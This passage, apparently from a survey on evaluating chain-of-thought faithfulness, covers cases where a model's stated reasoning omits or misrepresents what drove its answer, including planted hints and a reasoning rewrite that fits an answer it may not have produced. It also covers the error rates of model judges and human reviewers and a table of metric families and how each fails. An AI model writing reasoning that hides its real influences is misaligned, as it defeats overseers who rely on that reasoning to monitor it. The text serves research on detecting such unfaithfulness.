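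*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* collects nine tasks in which the chain of thought omits or misrepresents what drove the model's behaviour. Both human reviewers and leading models with optimized prompts frequently did no better than chance. The researchers chose these tasks because reading the chain of thought is likely to fail on them, so the result doesn't show how often judges fail in ordinary use.

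Even deciding whether a chain mentions a hint can be hard. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that measured faithfulness ranged from 69.7% to 82.6%, depending on how strict the classifier was. It recommends applying at least two classifiers to the same data and reporting the range, and warns against comparing figures from papers that used different classifiers.

A judge's errors matter most when unfaithful explanations are rare. Suppose 10% of explanations are unfaithful, and a judge catches 80% of those but also flags 20% of the faithful ones. It flags 26% of all explanations, and fewer than a third of its warnings are right. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the overall figure:

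True rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.10

This corrects the average but doesn't show which warnings are wrong. The evaluator also needs reliable labels for a sample of cases to estimate the error rates, and those labels may be wrong in the same cases as the judge.

### Does improving one metric improve the others?

If several metrics measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the rest. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tests this with a method called FaithMATE:

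1. The model writes several chains of thought for each question.
2. One metric scores them.
3. The researchers train the model on the highest-scoring chains, or train it to prefer those to the lowest-scoring ones.
4. They measure the trained model with the other metrics.

The experiments used three small models, two sets of multiple-choice questions and six metrics: Lanham's four tests, the unlearning test and CC-SHAP. When a model was trained on one of Lanham's tests, the score on another rose in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. About 36 of 72 would rise if the changes were random. Training on the unlearning test improved the other five metrics more consistently, in 24 of 30 comparisons on science and 23 of 25 on logic.

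Some metrics conflicted. Training on the test that adds mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 comparisons. This is probably because the paraphrasing test rewards answers that stay the same when the wording changes, while the other three tests reward answers that change when the reasoning does. The researchers also merged two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained on the test that cuts the reasoning short and the other on the test that replaces it with dots. The merged model's score on the first test rose from 0.12 to 0.38, but its paraphrasing score got worse.

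Shared gains don't prove that explanations became more faithful. In one example, the original model chose "a spa trip" as a good way to improve health, but its reasoning cast doubt on that answer. After training, its reasoning was that rest is good for health, so a spa trip fits. The new reasoning supports the answer but may not have produced it. Lanham's tests also score changes in the answer's probability, so a model that becomes more confident when it has its full reasoning could improve on several of them at once. The paper acknowledges that no gold-standard metric exists and says it measures agreement between metrics, not their validity.

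### Poor metrics or different properties?

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that metrics disagreed for models that classify rows of data, which left users unsure how to choose the most faithful explanation. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) later reported in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that metrics for written explanations can also disagree substantially. They used two metrics to choose which of a model's own explanations to include as examples in its prompts. The choice of metric changed which examples they selected and how much those examples helped. Selecting the explanations that either metric rated most faithful improved accuracy only slightly on average, and sometimes reduced it.

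The metrics may disagree because they are poor, since noise alone can cause a lot of disagreement. In the Causal Diagnosticity results, the average score over all tasks and both models is 0.73 for the dots test and 0.54 for adding mistakes. If their errors were independent, and ignoring ties, the two would disagree on 0.73 × 0.46 + 0.27 × 0.54, or 48% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. The metrics are also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Replacing a whole explanation with one short string of dots, instead of replacing every character, improved diagnosticity on three of the four tasks.

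The other reading is that the metrics and the labels measure different properties. The step-removal result supports this, because a metric that was merely noisy would score about 0.5, not 0.35. The hint experiment suggests that step removal measures whether the model used the text. A derivation written to fit a hinted answer can strongly affect that answer without disclosing the hint. Removing its steps then changes the answer, even though the label is correct that the text leaves out an influence. Zaman and Srivastava similarly argue in their hint study that a chain can omit a hint and still matter to the answer. The conflict between the paraphrasing and adding-mistakes results also fits this reading.

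Metrics can disagree because some are unreliable or because they measure different things. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by rerunning each metric after a harmless change, such as a different paraphrase or a second classifier. If the change reverses many of a metric's verdicts, that metric is unreliable. If two metrics are both stable but still disagree, they probably measure different things, and averaging them would hide the difference.

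As Sun argues, no single metric is enough for every task and application. The table below compares the main families of measures. Accuracy here means accuracy about the world.

| Family of measures | Accuracy | Completeness | Usefulness | Faithfulness | Access needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer keys and causal graphs | Yes | Partly | No | No | The explanation and a reference | Gives full marks to a true reason that the system didn't use |
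| Deletion scores | No | Partly | No | Partly | Output probabilities on edited inputs | Can miss a cause when another is sufficient |
| Concept effects | No | Only for the concepts tested | No | Yes, for the concepts tested | Many runs on edited inputs | Edits may change several concepts at once |
| Inserted words and hints | No | Only for the planted influence | No | Failures are informative, but passes prove little | Runs on edited inputs | Few answers change in strong models |
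| Altered reasoning | No | No | No | Tests whether the answer depended on the text | Control over the chain of thought | Can count self-correction as unfaithful |
| Unlearning | No | No | No | Tests whether the model relied on the stated knowledge | The model's weights | Chains can pass by accident |
| Prediction by a simulator | No | Partly | Yes | Indirectly | Runs on related inputs | A false reason can predict well if it is correlated with the real one |
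| Interchange interventions and circuits | No | Yes, if the test also covers the parts left out | No | Yes, for the internal computation | The model's activations | Several different accounts can pass |
| Replay of agent runs | No | No | Yes, for repairs | Partly | A run that evaluators can restore and repeat | A repair may work without correcting the original cause |
| Questionnaires | No | No | Only as readers perceive it | No | Readers | Satisfied readers may have learned nothing |
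| Tasks for people | No | No | Yes | No | Readers and correct answers | People can do well with an unfaithful explanation |
| Model judges | Partly | Weakly | No | Weakly | The text alone | Miss influences that leave no trace in the text |
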